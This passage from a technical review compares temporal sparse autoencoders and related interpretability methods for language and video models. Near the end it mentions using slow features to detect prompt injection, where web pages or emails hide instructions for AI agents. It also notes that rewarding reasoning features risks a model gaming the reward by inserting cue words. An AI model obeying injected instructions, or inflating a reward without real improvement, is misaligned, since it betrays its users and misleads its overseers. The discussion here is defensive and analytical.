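The test on stories has a similar problem. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, and Lubana and colleagues compared the codes of pairs of tokens. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while the other codes showed low similarity in general. However, tokens from the same event are also closer together on average. Comparing pairs within an event to equally distant pairs that cross a boundary would show whether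 the predictable codes respond to events or just drift with distance.

The clearest result is that the predictable code mostly resembles the slowly varying part of the activations, while the novel code mostly resembles the quickly varying part. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slow and a fast half with equal energy, then measured how similar each code was to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs were in between, at about 0.36 and 0.54. In conversations between a user and an assistant, the predictable code also separated the two speakers.

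During training, the novel code can reconstruct most of the activation alone, which sometimes leaves the predictable code useless, much as dynamic codes can make a static code collapse. This happened often with Llama models until Lubana and colleagues changed how the novel code selects its active features. The predictable code is also dense, with no limit on the number of active features. The team therefore described only the novel code's features, although the predictable code is the one that contains the context.

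### How "slow" differs from "predictable"

The two assumptions lead to similar results on a long passage about one topic, but not on a price list such as "apples 3, pears 5, plums 4". Words and numbers alternate quickly in the list, so the contrastive loss of a T-SAE discourages high-level features from tracking the alternation. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the prediction at a number can draw selectively on the earlier numbers, so "this is a number" can become part of the predictable code.

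T-SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis also differ when the topic changes. A T-SAE computes its features from the current activation only, so a high-level feature can switch on at the first word that reveals the new topic. Temporal Feature Analysis builds the predictable code from earlier tokens, so the new topic appears first in the novel code and can move to the predictable code only as the text continues.

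Neither method has a counterpart to s, the single code for the whole sequence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) offers the closest parallel. It averages the activations over one turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the average x̄. In one version, a second SAE describes the differences x_t − x̄, which correspond to the dynamic codes. This version reconstructed single tokens less accurately than an ordinary SAE with the same number of active features (a relative error of 0.212 versus 0.162). It also makes cause and effect hard to trace, because adding the same vector to every token's activation changes x̄ but none of the differences.

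A language model judging which of two feature lists described a reply more completely chose the averaged features in 87.9 percent of comparisons. For the incorrect reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95", the averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's features concerned only digits and arithmetic. But averaging also loses detail. When the judge had to use a list of features to identify the matching text among ten, it succeeded 73.9 percent of the time with averaged features and 95.0 percent with the strongest features of an ordinary SAE.

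### Slow features need not be about meaning

Many properties of a text stay the same from one token to the next but are not part of its meaning, such as which language it is in, whether it is in capital letters or whether it is inside a block of code. A contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens rewards features for all of them. It also discourages meaningful features that are not smooth, and Der and colleagues observe that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text.

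Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested how much features depend on particular words. They trained several kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and looked for a feature that detects backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. On the original passages, the T-SAE was the best at detecting the five kinds of reasoning they tested. They then rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. On the rewritten passages, the T-SAE's backtracking feature detected fewer than 5 percent of the cases, while an SAE trained on the average activation of a whole passage detected 66 percent.

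The test used one feature per kind of reasoning, and Wang and colleagues chose each feature before removing the cues. They could easily have picked a detector of "wait" even if the T-SAE also had a more abstract feature. The result therefore shows that the obvious feature to pick is unreliable, but the T-SAE may still contain information about backtracking. Another test used the features to match two passages from the same document that shared few words. The T-SAE ranked the right passage in the top five 64.1 percent of the time, more often than an ordinary SAE. An SAE trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage reached 77.0 percent.

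The true factors behind a language model's activations are unknown, unlike those in Sprites, so exam subjects and parts of speech serve as proxies. A probe may fail because the SAE lost the information or because the language model never represented it in that form. Steering tests whether a feature has an effect, but not whether the two groups of features are separate. A closer equivalent of the swap test would insert the high-level features of one text into another and let the model continue. If the two groups are separate, the topic should change while the grammar still fits. Bhalla and colleagues do not report such a test.

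### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object to dividing the features in advance. In their SAE, each feature j has a state h_j that carries over from one token to the next:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and training sets λ_j between 0 and 0.999. With λ_j = 0.9, a state loses half its value in about 7 tokens, and with 0.999 in about 690. Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. The slowest features predicted the subject of an exam question nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels, which supports the link between slowness and topic. But slow features activated more often at punctuation and conjunctions than fast ones did, and their descriptions were less accurate (0.79 compared with 0.89 on Gemma).

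Luo and colleagues also trained their own T-SAEs. The high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long their features lasted. On Gemma, the smoothness of the two groups matched what Bhalla and colleagues had reported. On Pythia, the high-level group was more abrupt than the low-level one, at 0.18 and 0.11, whereas the original paper had found 0.09 and 0.17. The two papers used the same layer and the same split, so either the result depends on details of training or one of the papers has a mistake.

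One possible use is to detect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. Luo and colleagues trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with fast features and ordinary SAEs, but stayed higher with slow features. Part of this advantage comes from the method itself, because a slow state is a running average that still includes the injection. This is useful for raising an alarm, but it doesn't show that the language model still represents the injection at the later tokens.

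Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) brought the contrastive loss back to video in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, frame by frame. The correlation between neighbouring frames was 0.435 in the raw activations but 0.277 in the features of an ordinary SAE, because competition between features made different ones active from one frame to the next. Adding a contrastive loss raised the features' correlation to 0.299. Giving the loss a higher weight and dividing the features into two groups raised it to 0.462, but made reconstruction worse. That correlation is higher than in the raw activations, which suggests that the loss can impose stability that isn't in the model.

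### Following a model through reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a T-SAE to study reinforcement learning in which a language model attempts mathematics problems and gets a reward for each correct final answer. The study sorted problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts, then trained separate models on easy, medium and hard ones. Medium problems helped most, while hard ones often made the model worse. One reason is that a rare correct answer to a hard problem may come from guessing, which training then reinforces.

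To see what changed inside the models, the study trained one T-SAE on a model trained on all the problems. It then applied this T-SAE unchanged to the other models, so that each feature corresponded to the same direction in every model. A score measured how strongly each feature responds to a prepared list of reasoning words. This score rose only with training on easy problems for 5 features, only with medium problems for 4, and only with hard problems for 35.

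The study interprets the 35 as new reasoning features, but the score can't distinguish reasoning from the words that usually accompany it. The T-SAE failed to make the same distinction in the test by Wang and colleagues. In the study's examples, training on hard problems strengthened features for filler words, for the letters that label points in geometry and for the code for subscripts. The fixed T-SAE may also describe some models better than others, since it learned from only one of them.

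The study then used the features to guide training. It gave more weight to tokens that were followed by large changes in the reasoning features, and when all attempts at a problem had the same result, it used the activity of these features as the reward. The average score on five mathematics tests was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all problems. Most of this gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from three problems to five (10.0 to 16.7 percent). Rewarding the features directly is also risky, because if they respond mainly to cue words, a model can earn the reward by writing "therefore" more often without reasoning any better.
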